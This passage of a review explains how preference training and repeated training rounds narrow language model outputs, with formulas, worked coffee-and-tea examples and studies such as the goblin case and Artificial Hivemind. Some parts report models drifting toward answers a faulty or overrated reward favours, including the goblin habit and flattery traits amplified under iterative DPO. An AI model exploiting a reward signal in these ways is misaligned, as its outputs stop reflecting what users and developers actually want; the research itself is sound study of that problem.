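As β gets smaller, tea's share eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the forward KL penalty, but exponentially in 1/β under the usual penalty. Forward KL therefore doesn't guarantee variety, but it makes more difference than the 2025 preprint suggests, which attributes coverage mainly to other factors. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* lists the type of penalty among the factors that shape the target.

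Xiao and colleagues point out that, for a broad family of divergences, changing the penalty does not correct a lopsided reference model. For example, if the reference model suggests coffee 90% of the time but 60% of people prefer tea, a model trained with forward KL at β = 1 still suggests coffee 85% of the time.

### Is maximising average reward the cause?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, place the cause in the reward term itself. Training maximises the average reward, and an answer that the model gives often contributes more to the average, so training adjusts its probability more strongly. For answers i and j, they derive

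d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average.

Suppose answers A and B are both correct and earn 1, while everything else earns 0. The model gives A 30% of the time, B 20% and wrong answers 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.5. Multiplying each answer's advantage by its probability gives 0.15 for A and 0.10 for B, so A's lead over B grows even though the two are equally good. This could help explain why the Qwen model converged on a single number.

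Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable, even with equal rewards, is too strong for RLHF. As the wrong answers disappear, the advantages of A and B shrink and the drift slows. If A and B were the only possible answers, both advantages would be zero and the equation would predict no drift. The theorem also covers only training on the average reward, without a KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues accept that a KL penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse, but say developers must tune it carefully.

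The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by how often the answer appears in the current group of samples. This removes the advantage that frequent answers get from being sampled more often, and in the simplified model the probabilities can settle in proportion to the rewards. Tests on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid solutions, measured what share of those solutions the trained model found.

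| | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Rules for DNA interactions | 9.5% | 61% |

The gains are large, but the result for causal graphs depends heavily on the settings. With groups of four samples instead of 16, the method found only 17.6% of the solutions.

It would also be hard to apply to conversation. HypoSpace has a finite list of solutions, so a program can count repeats. Two pieces of advice rarely have the same wording, so someone would have to decide which ones count as the same answer. Preference rewards are also a problem because the Bradley–Terry formula determines only the differences between them. Rewards of 1.41 and 1 would give coffee about 58% of the suggestions, while rewards of 0.41 and 0, which describe the same preferences, would give it 100%. *MaD-RL* (2026) avoids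 this by building the rewards from a chosen distribution of answers, but the developer has to know in advance what that distribution should be.

### Training that stops short or overshoots

Most of these results describe the optimum, which real training may never reach. A model that starts at 50% coffee and moves towards 98% will pass 60% on the way, so stopping early can bring it closer to the 60% vote. Xiao and colleagues write that OpenAI appears to have used early stopping, but object that this reduces the bias without eliminating it, because the training target itself is wrong.

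If the reference model already strongly favours one answer, stopping training early can even leave the model further from people's preferences than finishing would. Suppose 40% of people prefer coffee, and full training would move the model from choosing coffee 90% of the time to 86%. Finishing training then brings the model closest to 40%. A single stopping point cannot suit every prompt.

A better training target can help even if the model never reaches it. GX-Chen and colleagues compared versions of Qwen from different points in training. The models trained with MARA were as accurate as those trained the ordinary way, and their answers were more varied.

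Training can also make a model favour the majority's choice more strongly than people do. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum and not during training, which makes overfitting easier. The data often add to this risk. In HH and PRISM, only one person judged each prompt, so if coffee won its only comparison with tea, the data show a preference of 100 to 0. DPO can keep lowering its loss on such a pair by widening the gap between the two answers without limit. The model can learn that opinion is split 60 to 40 only by generalising from similar pairs in which other people chose differently.

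Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Raheja and Pochhi describe as an answer to this problem, replaces DPO's loss with a squared error around a fixed gap. This limits how far one-sided preference data can move the model, but it also weakens the effect of real majorities. In the form they give, with β = 0.1 and an indifferent reference model, a 60% majority becomes 88%, compared with 98% under DPO. Typicality bias can still narrow a model under any of these methods if they treat the bias as part of the reward.

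### When the majority answer is the right one

Sharpening a majority is useful when the minority has made a mistake. If annotators compare two programs, only one of which works, and 60% pick the working one, a model that matched the vote would recommend the broken program 40% of the time. A model trained at β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives both programs equal probability, would recommend it less than 2% of the time. Slocum and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why their models got worse at high values of λ. Annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in the HH data, and researchers think much of this disagreement is random error.

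Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer. But it is seldom clear from the preference data which prompts those are, because errors and minority tastes look alike there. Soft preference learning, as tested, applies one λ to every prompt, so it makes the same compromise for programming questions as for poems. Sinha and colleagues warn that protecting diversity can also protect undesirable answers if the reward does not penalise them enough.

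Even on pure matters of taste, suggesting each option in proportion to its popularity may not please the most people. If 60% of users want coffee, 40% want tea, and each asks for one suggestion, a model that always suggests coffee satisfies 60% of them, while one that suggests coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The case for variety is stronger when one person wants several ideas, when the model can learn what each user likes, or when millions of people would otherwise get the same advice.

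Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model answering the question about income inequality should ideally reflect the range of views in the population. Sampling in proportion to the survey would do that across many users, but each user would still get a single view, chosen by chance. A model could inform everyone better by listing all four options and how popular each is, and it could give that same answer every time. Xiao and colleagues describe a restaurant chain deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know how many customers prefer each, so a model that accurately reported the split would be more useful than one that recommended the dishes in proportion to it.

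Reproducing the spread of opinion makes most sense when people use a model to simulate a population or to generate ideas. Even then, preference matching can only reproduce the opinions in the data. If 40 contractors supplied the judgements, the model would match those contractors' preferences, including any they had only because they were tired.

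## Does the narrowing build up from one round of training to the next?

Narrowing can build up because developers often collect the next set of preferences on answers from a model they have already trained. How much it builds up depends on which model each round of training starts from, how much older data the developer keeps, and who judges the answers. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this effect in a commercial model.

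The loop has four steps:

1. A model trained on earlier preferences writes candidate answers to new prompts.
2. Annotators choose among those answers.
3. The developer trains a model on the choices, either through a reward model or by having the model imitate the chosen answers.
4. The new model writes the candidates for the next round.

Repeating the process can help because a reward model can misjudge answers unlike those it learned from, and fresh comparisons can correct it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, cite InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Gemini among the systems trained in repeated rounds. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that repeated rounds of DPO consistently beat a single round, though they require more resources because each round involves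 generating and judging new answers.

*The Diversity Problem in Preference Learning*, a blog post, describes the drawback that people vote on the answers they see, which are mostly the model's common ones. The author adds that these answers may be common because they are better, but isn't sure anyone has checked.

### A worked example over 20 rounds

In an invented example, 60% of people prefer coffee to tea, and the model starts by suggesting each half the time. In each round, the model writes two independent suggestions per prompt, an annotator picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks exactly.

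If both suggestions are coffee, the annotator has to pick coffee. If there is one of each, coffee wins 60% of the time. So if the current model suggests coffee with probability p, the next one suggests it with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

After one round, this gives 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 55%. The table continues the calculation and also shows what happens if a fixed part of each round's training data comes from the original half-and-half model.

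| Rounds completed | Coffee's share, no original data | Pairs offering both drinks, no original data | Coffee's share, 10% original data | Coffee's share, 50% original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 48% | 59% | 54% |
| 4 | 69% | 43% | 65% | 55% |
| 10 | 89% | 20% | 75% | 55% |
| 20 | 99% | 3% | 79% | 55% |

Nobody's taste changes in this example, but 99% of the answers picked in round 20 are coffee, so someone who counted them might conclude that hardly anyone likes tea. The real split of 60 to 40 would show up only in the few comparisons that still offered both drinks.

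### What repeated selection does in theory

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the general case. People see K candidates and choose among them according to the Bradley–Terry model, extended to more than two options. The next model then imitates the choices. Its probability of giving answer x is

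p_next(x) = p(x) · E[ K·exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + the sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 candidates) ]

The expectation E averages over the candidates that x might be compared with. It is above 1 for answers that usually win these comparisons, so they gain probability, and below 1 for the others, which lose probability.

With a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r(x)) and rescales, so t rounds are equivalent to one round of RLHF with β = 1/t. Ten gentle rounds therefore have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1, which raises coffee from 50% to 98%. With only two candidates, coffee reaches 89% after ten rounds, because the annotator has no choice to make when both candidates are coffee.

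Ferbach and colleagues also proved that if the training data contain only selected answers, the process ends with only the top-rated answers remaining. In every round, the average of exp(r), where r is an answer's rating, rises by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). Answers that tie for the top rating keep their original proportions relative to each other.

The experiments used toy data and small images, not chat. In the main experiment, a model generated 50,000 images per round, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. A simulated user who liked aeroplanes chose 2,500 of them for retraining. Within ten rounds the model was producing almost nothing but aeroplanes. Similar selection happens with real image generators. Midjourney users receive four pictures and ask for a larger version of the one they like, and the public JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged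 pictures.

Another of their experiments is closer to typicality bias. The simulated user had no favourite class and preferred the images that an automatic classifier could identify most confidently. The ten classes still became unequal in frequency, apparently because some are easier to identify than others. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal in frequency, and the images still became easier to identify.

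Later papers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) allows raters to have different tastes, and again finds that the process stabilises if the share of reference data is large enough. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies two models that can train on each other's output, and describes one model's images drifting towards warm colours as training continues.

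*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) adds a second selector. A company filters the model's answers by its own criteria, and the public then decides which of the released answers to share and keep. If both have the same favourites, variety disappears exponentially fast. If their favourites overlap, only the overlap survives. If they have no favourites in common, the company's survive and the public only chooses among them. These results describe the limit after endless rounds, when the original data make up a negligible share, so we can infer little from them about a product that goes through five rounds.

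### Starting afresh or continuing from the last model

In ordinary RLHF, whether the effect accumulates depends heavily on the reference model, because training multiplies that model's odds. If the developer uses the same reference model in every round and people's tastes don't change, the target stays the same. With β = 1 and a reference model that suggests both drinks equally often, the trained model suggests coffee 60% of the time after the first round and still does after the tenth.

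If each round's model becomes the reference for the next, every round multiplies the odds of coffee by 1.5. Over five rounds, coffee's share rises from 50% to 60%, 69%, 77%, 84% and then 88%. With β = 0.1, it reaches 98% after one round and 99.97% after two.

Returning to the original reference model does not remove the problem of similar candidates. If the model that writes them suggests coffee 98% of the time, only about 34 of 1,000 pairs will offer both drinks. Those 34 comparisons can still be used to estimate a 60-to-40 preference for coffee, but with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If the writing model suggests coffee 99.97% of the time, 1,000 pairs will probably include none that offer both drinks.

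In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave small and medium-sized language models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or a mystical tone, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The team counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later.

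When the models only imitated their predecessors' answers and each cycle started from the original model, the traits mostly faded or held steady. Amplification was rare, and small changes could prevent it. In one set-up, training on 24 starting examples made a model steadily more superstitious, but with 26 examples the trait nearly vanished by the sixth cycle. In a version that used free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification.

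Preference training gave a different result. The team used DPO and always marked the latest model's answer as preferred over the original model's, to imitate users who like each update better than the first version. When training continued from the previous cycle's model, the traits often kept growing until they reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly did not grow, and in the one exception, growth stopped after the second cycle.

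This is the best evidence that restarting limits the build-up, but it concerns the strength of a trait rather than the variety of answers. The two can move in opposite directions. In the superstition runs, a measure of the text's unpredictability rose at first as the trait grew, and fell in the runs where the answers became incoherent. Also, no people judged the answers, and a rule that always prefers the newest model is harsher than real annotation.

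### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes the best-documented real case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time.

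With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common. OpenAI found that most of them came from conversations where the user had selected "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as other ChatGPT responses.

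The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's answers from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with its answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with goblins or gremlins higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of the creatures became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the instructions. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar spread in training for reasoning, where a model's answers to unsolved questions become less varied once it settles on fewer answers to the questions it has solved.

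OpenAI then describes how the habit could grow with further training. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model began to mention them more often. Some of its answers were then used for supervised fine-tuning, which made it even more likely to mention goblins. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

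In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. In response, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that told the model never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

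The case shows that a habit can persist after the setting that produced it is gone, and that one model's answers enter the next model's training data. It does not show how much this reuse contributed to the habit, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had traced the problem, so the faulty reward may have acted on that model directly. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to train a version without the goblin examples, and it does not report having done so.

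OpenAI found the reuse in fine-tuning data and mentions preference data only as another place where such answers could end up. The fault lay in a reward signal, and nothing in the account suggests that tired annotators were involved. OpenAI does not explain how it built the reward, so people's recorded preferences may or may not have contributed.

Goblins are also easy to notice. Users and employees spotted the odd word when it kept appearing, but few people would notice if a certain kind of advice slowly disappeared.

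### Rare answers can vanish by chance

Variety can shrink from round to round when models are trained on the output of earlier models, even if nobody selects among the outputs. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse and distinguish two stages. Models first lose rare content, and later their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

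The simplest cause is sampling. In the earlier example, a model suggests kvass once in every hundred answers. When each new model learns only from a limited sample of the previous one's answers, kvass's share drifts up and down by chance, but if it reaches zero, it stays there. Eventually only one drink remains. Each drink's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so kvass has a 1% chance of taking over and a 99% chance of disappearing. Unlike selection by annotators, which removes unpopular answers, sampling removes rare answers however much people like them.

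Shumailov and colleagues tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They trained each generation on text produced by the previous one. Later generations produced more text that was likely under the first model, along with some strange passages that the first model would never have produced. Their performance on real text got worse, but only slightly if each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the original data.

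Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually keep their old data when they add new data. They trained a series of small models on simple children's stories. Errors on held-out stories grew with every generation when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed the same or fell when the output was added to the earlier data.

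They also explained the difference with a simplified mathematical model. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, each new generation's output is a smaller share of the whole, so generation i adds error in proportion to 1/i² and the total stays below a fixed bound.

Rare content can disappear even when average error stays low. In the same paper, a model of human faces trained on accumulated data still produced both men and women, but no longer seemed to produce glasses and other accessories. When new data replaced the old instead, the model ended up producing a single face.

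In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) review the debate and find eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data, but they consider the loss of rare content a real threat. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone, which is compatible with both positions.

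This debate is mostly about the text that models first learn from, and its reassuring side may not carry over to preference data. Developers want comparisons of answers from the model they are currently training, as Lambert explains, so they have a reason to retire old comparisons. If they do, preference data are closer to the case where new data replace old. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments also didn't include selection by annotators, and such selection would reduce variety further.

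### AI judges in place of annotators

Many developers now have an AI model judge the candidate answers. In the most automated version, which *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes in its review of earlier work, a language model writes both the prompts and the candidates. The data then contains neither people's requests nor their preferences.

An AI judge can be more reliable than a hurried person. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with crowd workers on text classification tasks from 14 published papers. The researchers gave 165 crowd workers 20 texts each, half easy and half difficult. The models agreed with the papers' human coders about as often as those coders agreed with each other, while the crowd workers agreed with the coders less often. But sorting texts by written rules differs from choosing the nicer of two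 replies, and developers should not always want high agreement.

An AI judge that always picks the most popular answer would score very well on a test of agreement with the majority, but it would turn a 60 to 40 vote into 100 to 0 before training begins. In the drinks example, the judge would pick tea only when both suggestions were tea, so tea's share would be squared each round. After three rounds, it would have fallen from 50% to 25%, then 6%, then 0.4%, whereas with human annotators it would still be 35%.

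A developer could reduce this effect by using several different judges, or by recording the probability of each verdict instead of only the winner. Both remedies work only if the judges reflect how people's opinions are divided. A developer who keeps the same judge for ten rounds also repeats its biases ten times, such as the secular lean that Ghate and colleagues found, whereas a pool of human annotators changes over time.

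Gauthier and colleagues examined a related danger in the reward model. The trained model moves towards answers that the reward model currently overrates. This shift determines which answers appear in the next comparisons, which are supposed to correct the reward model's errors. In a simulation with known true preferences, a model trained in the standard way first improved and then drifted away from the best answer. This was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences.

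Their remedy adjusts each answer's score according to how training on that answer would change the reward model. They tried it on a small Llama model over 500 rounds, with a fixed copy of Llama as the judge. A different AI model compared the results on 817 questions. The version that doesn't need the judge's preferences to select answers won 242 comparisons against standard training, lost 201 and tied 374. That is a modest gain in quality, and the experiment did not measure variety.

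### Annotators who use chatbots

AI verdicts can also enter the data without the developer's knowledge. In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that multiple contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models were fired for using AI to do the work. The work included evaluation tasks, and internal rules prohibited ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors, according to *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026). OpenAI has thousands of contractors, and the dismissals do not show how many others use AI without getting caught.

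The usual estimate of how many crowd workers use language models comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise texts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a program that detects synthetic text. The figure may not apply to preference annotation, because a chatbot saves a lot of work on a summary but little on a choice between two answers, unless the annotator also has to read long texts or write an explanation.

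Suppose that 30% of annotators paste both answers into the same chatbot and copy its verdict. If the chatbot always chooses coffee, coffee's recorded share rises from 60% to 0.7 × 60% + 30% = 72%. If it always chooses tea, coffee's share falls to 42% and tea wins the majority. In either case, the developer would believe that all these votes came from different people.

Annotators who don't use a chatbot at work may still pick up its style from using one elsewhere. If they come to expect short headings and cheerful openings, they may mark down answers that lack them, and the next model will produce more of both. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, modelled this by shifting people's tastes slightly towards the model's average output after every round. They cite studies in which AI writing assistants changed people's opinions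 and made their writing more alike.

In the main experiment, an image model generated 10,000 pictures per round and a simulated user chose 5,000 for retraining. When the user initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplane pictures rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the user initially preferred cats, cat pictures came to dominate instead. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, all ten classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

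The collapse in this experiment comes mainly from selection, not from changing tastes. The user had a strong favourite from the beginning, and their tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output each round. Ferbach and colleagues had already found the same collapse with fixed tastes. Wei and colleagues report that changing the rate mostly affected how fast tastes drifted, not whether one class took over.

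The drift is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured it in preference annotators. It could even go the other way. ChatGPT's users complained about overfamiliarity after seeing a lot of it, so people who read chatbot answers all day might start to give lower ratings to a familiar style.

### No public record across rounds

No public dataset seems to track the variety of preference data over several rounds of training. Gradual loss of variety in real products is therefore inferred from formulas, small experiments and the goblin case. To measure it, a company would need to give each successive model the same prompts, keep all the candidate answers, including the ones nobody chose, and record who or what judged them. The large companies may already have much of this data from earlier rounds.

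Researchers would also have to separate the loop's effect from that of other changes between versions. If candidate answers grow more alike, the cause could be new guidelines, a different supplier of annotators or a smaller β. To isolate the loop's effect, researchers could train two copies of a model for several rounds with the same annotators, one on its own candidates and the other on candidates from a fixed and varied source.

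## Which model behaviours become narrower?

Researchers lack records that span several rounds of training, so they mostly look for narrowing in what finished models write. They have found it in the names of fictional characters, one-word choices, numbers meant to be random, opinions, and replies to users who are wrong. Few of these studies compare models with and without preference training, so they provide better evidence that the outputs are narrow than of why.

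### How researchers measure variety

Researchers can count the distinct words and phrases in a model's answers to the same request, but this measures only variety of wording, so a model can score well by telling one joke in 50 ways. To compare meanings, they usually have an embedding model turn each answer into a long list of numbers, then calculate the cosine similarity of two lists. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Even this is imperfect. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites evidence that automatic measures capture the surface of a text but reflect its meaning poorly.

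| What researchers compare | Typical measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Number of distinct words and phrases | Many phrasings of one idea |
| Meaning | Cosine similarity | Answers that look alike only because they address the same request |
| Names and single words | Chance that two answers match | Anything longer than a name or a word |
| Random choices | Distance from the distribution the user asked for | Requests with no correct distribution |
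| Opinions | Share of answers on each side | Different reasons for the same opinion |
| Agreement between models | How likely one model's answers are among the others' | Whether the unusual answers are any good |

None of these measures accounts for quality. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) points out that raw diversity is misleading when many of the answers are poor, because nonsensical answers vary widely.

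### Do different companies' models write the same things?

The best-known claim that model behaviour becomes narrower comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had 25 models answer each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when describing a range of iPhone cases.

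Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. A similarity of 0.8 between them is therefore less remarkable than it seems beside the score of about 0.1 for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers shared by Jiang's team. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale.

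The paper's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of these answers and weavers in 13.6%, compared with 90.2% and 3.3% in the answers Jiang's team had collected. The models therefore mostly used one metaphor, with many rare alternatives. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

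It is unclear whether people would write more varied metaphors for time than models do, because the comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors from crowd workers in a small pilot, but suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided the problems with similarity scores by asking models for single words and counting exact matches. The study gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each.

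| Request | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| A desert | Sahara | 99% |
| A tree | Oak | 95% |
| A tool | Hammer | 95% |
| A vegetable | Carrot | 92% |
| Any word | Serendipity | 46% |
| A virtue | Honesty | 23% |

When models did not name ketchup as a condiment, 91% of their answers were mustard. Oak also came first 95% of the time when models could answer at any length, so the one-word limit did not create the pattern. The models were not simply repeating the most common words either, because "potato" appears more often in text than "carrot" but made up only 4 of 828 answers.

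Parikh also compared the models' answers with psychologists' records of what people say when asked to name members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that both datasets covered.

Reward models may encourage this sameness. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and found that reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well where people disagreed or where the answers were about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will favour it for no good reason. Part of the weaker match is to be expected, however, because when average human ratings hardly differ, small errors in those averages can make even a perfect judge look less accurate.

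### The same names in story after story

The missing woman named Elara, who opened three stories in the tests of verbalized sampling, is a regular in AI fiction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. They measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name:

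Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of named characters and cᵢ is the number with name i. If 22 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 78 have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is (22 × 21)/(100 × 99), or 4.7%.

With no special instructions, the average was 7.3%, and a model typically gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters. Some of these names are also popular with parents, but far less so. Leo accounted for 16.6% of the characters in French stories and 0.7% of births in the French register.

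Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most common names, new favourites replaced them. Gemma named 44 characters Hemlock, and Llama 3.3, which had rarely named its characters before the ban, named 78 Zorvath. Many of the new names were invented, and the share of names in English stories that appear in US records fell from 52% to 20%.

A two-step method worked much better. The model first wrote the story with blanks for the names, then suggested five sets of names with probabilities. This reduced the chance of a match by 89% on average. When software also tracked the names already used and rejected common ones, the chance fell to 0.4%. The models could therefore still produce many other names, though they used a narrow range by default. The study does not establish that the plots also became more varied.

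Different wording can also make answers look more varied than they are. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, an embedding-based estimate of how many independent directions the answers vary in rose from 44 to 120. The most common idea made up a smaller share of the answers, but the effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

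### Random numbers that are not random

When a model is asked to choose at random between equally good options, it should pick each about equally often. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports tests of this kind on GPT-4o, with 200 separate calls for each request. Asked for a number from 1 to 5 with equal chances, GPT-4o gave the same number 94.3% of the time. It chose 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% of calls for a number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

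The paper measures such failures by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual shares. If a user asks for A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model always gives A, both shares are off by 0.3 and the distance is 0.3. Across five tasks, the researchers tried eight ways of asking for one choice per call, including step-by-step reasoning and examples, and the average distance never fell below 0.43. When they asked for a whole list of choices or for the probabilities in a single call, it was 0.03. Asking for everything at once therefore restored variety, as it does in verbalized sampling.

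Separate calls matter to researchers who simulate surveys with models. The same paper had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions as people of different ages, incomes and political parties. In a smaller test with 50 repeats, 57% of the combinations of person and question produced the same answer every time. A real person might also repeat an answer, so that alone isn't a serious fault. The larger problem is that the pooled answers were 0.46 away from real survey results. A single request for the distribution of opinion reduced the gap to 0.22.

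Some models newer than GPT-4o (2024) have the same weakness. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, scored seven models' choices from 0 (always the same) to 1 (perfectly even), with explicit reasoning switched off. On English text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, GPT 5.1 scored 0.60 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78. Kimi's score fell to 0.18 in Chinese, so a model's behaviour in one language can be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

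### Can a model still argue for the other side?

For opinions, the difference between a narrow default and a lost ability to adapt matters in practice. A model that suggests a meat dish by default can still help a vegan if it changes the recipe when they mention their diet. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call the narrow default "default collapse" and the failure to adapt "steerability loss". They tested whether training that causes one also causes the other.

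They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, which gave 12 runs per model. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 by supervised fine-tuning, and also tried DPO on the first and RLHF on the second. At regular points in training, they gave the models new questions and measured three things:

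- which answer the model chose when the prompt mentioned no perspective
- whether it could follow instructions to answer from either perspective
- whether it could identify which answer expressed which perspective

With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all questions. They also favoured it on work and family life, two subjects left out of training, and when answering in their own words. The models were highly steerable at first, but longer training made them worse at following instructions to take the other side. A weaker KL penalty had the same effect with RLHF and DPO. By the end of fine-tuning, Llama's steerability was close to zero, and it chose the trained side whichever side the prompt asked for.

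When the models failed to follow an instruction, they usually also failed to identify the answer that matched it. They seldom refused to give an answer they recognised as right. The team then gave the final Llama models a little extra training in matching answers to perspectives, without asking them to adopt any. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default.

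This quick recovery suggests that training had made the other perspective hard to elicit but had not erased it. Some models that had stopped choosing the other side from a list could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weaked that ability too. However, the prompts for recognition and steering were worded similarly, so practice with one may have directly helped with the other.

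These experiments show what one-sided training can do, not what has happened to ChatGPT or Claude. Every training example favoured the same side unless the team deliberately added disagreement, whereas companies train on many values and tasks at once. The loss was also not specific to preference training, since supervised fine-tuning caused it too.

### Agreement with the user

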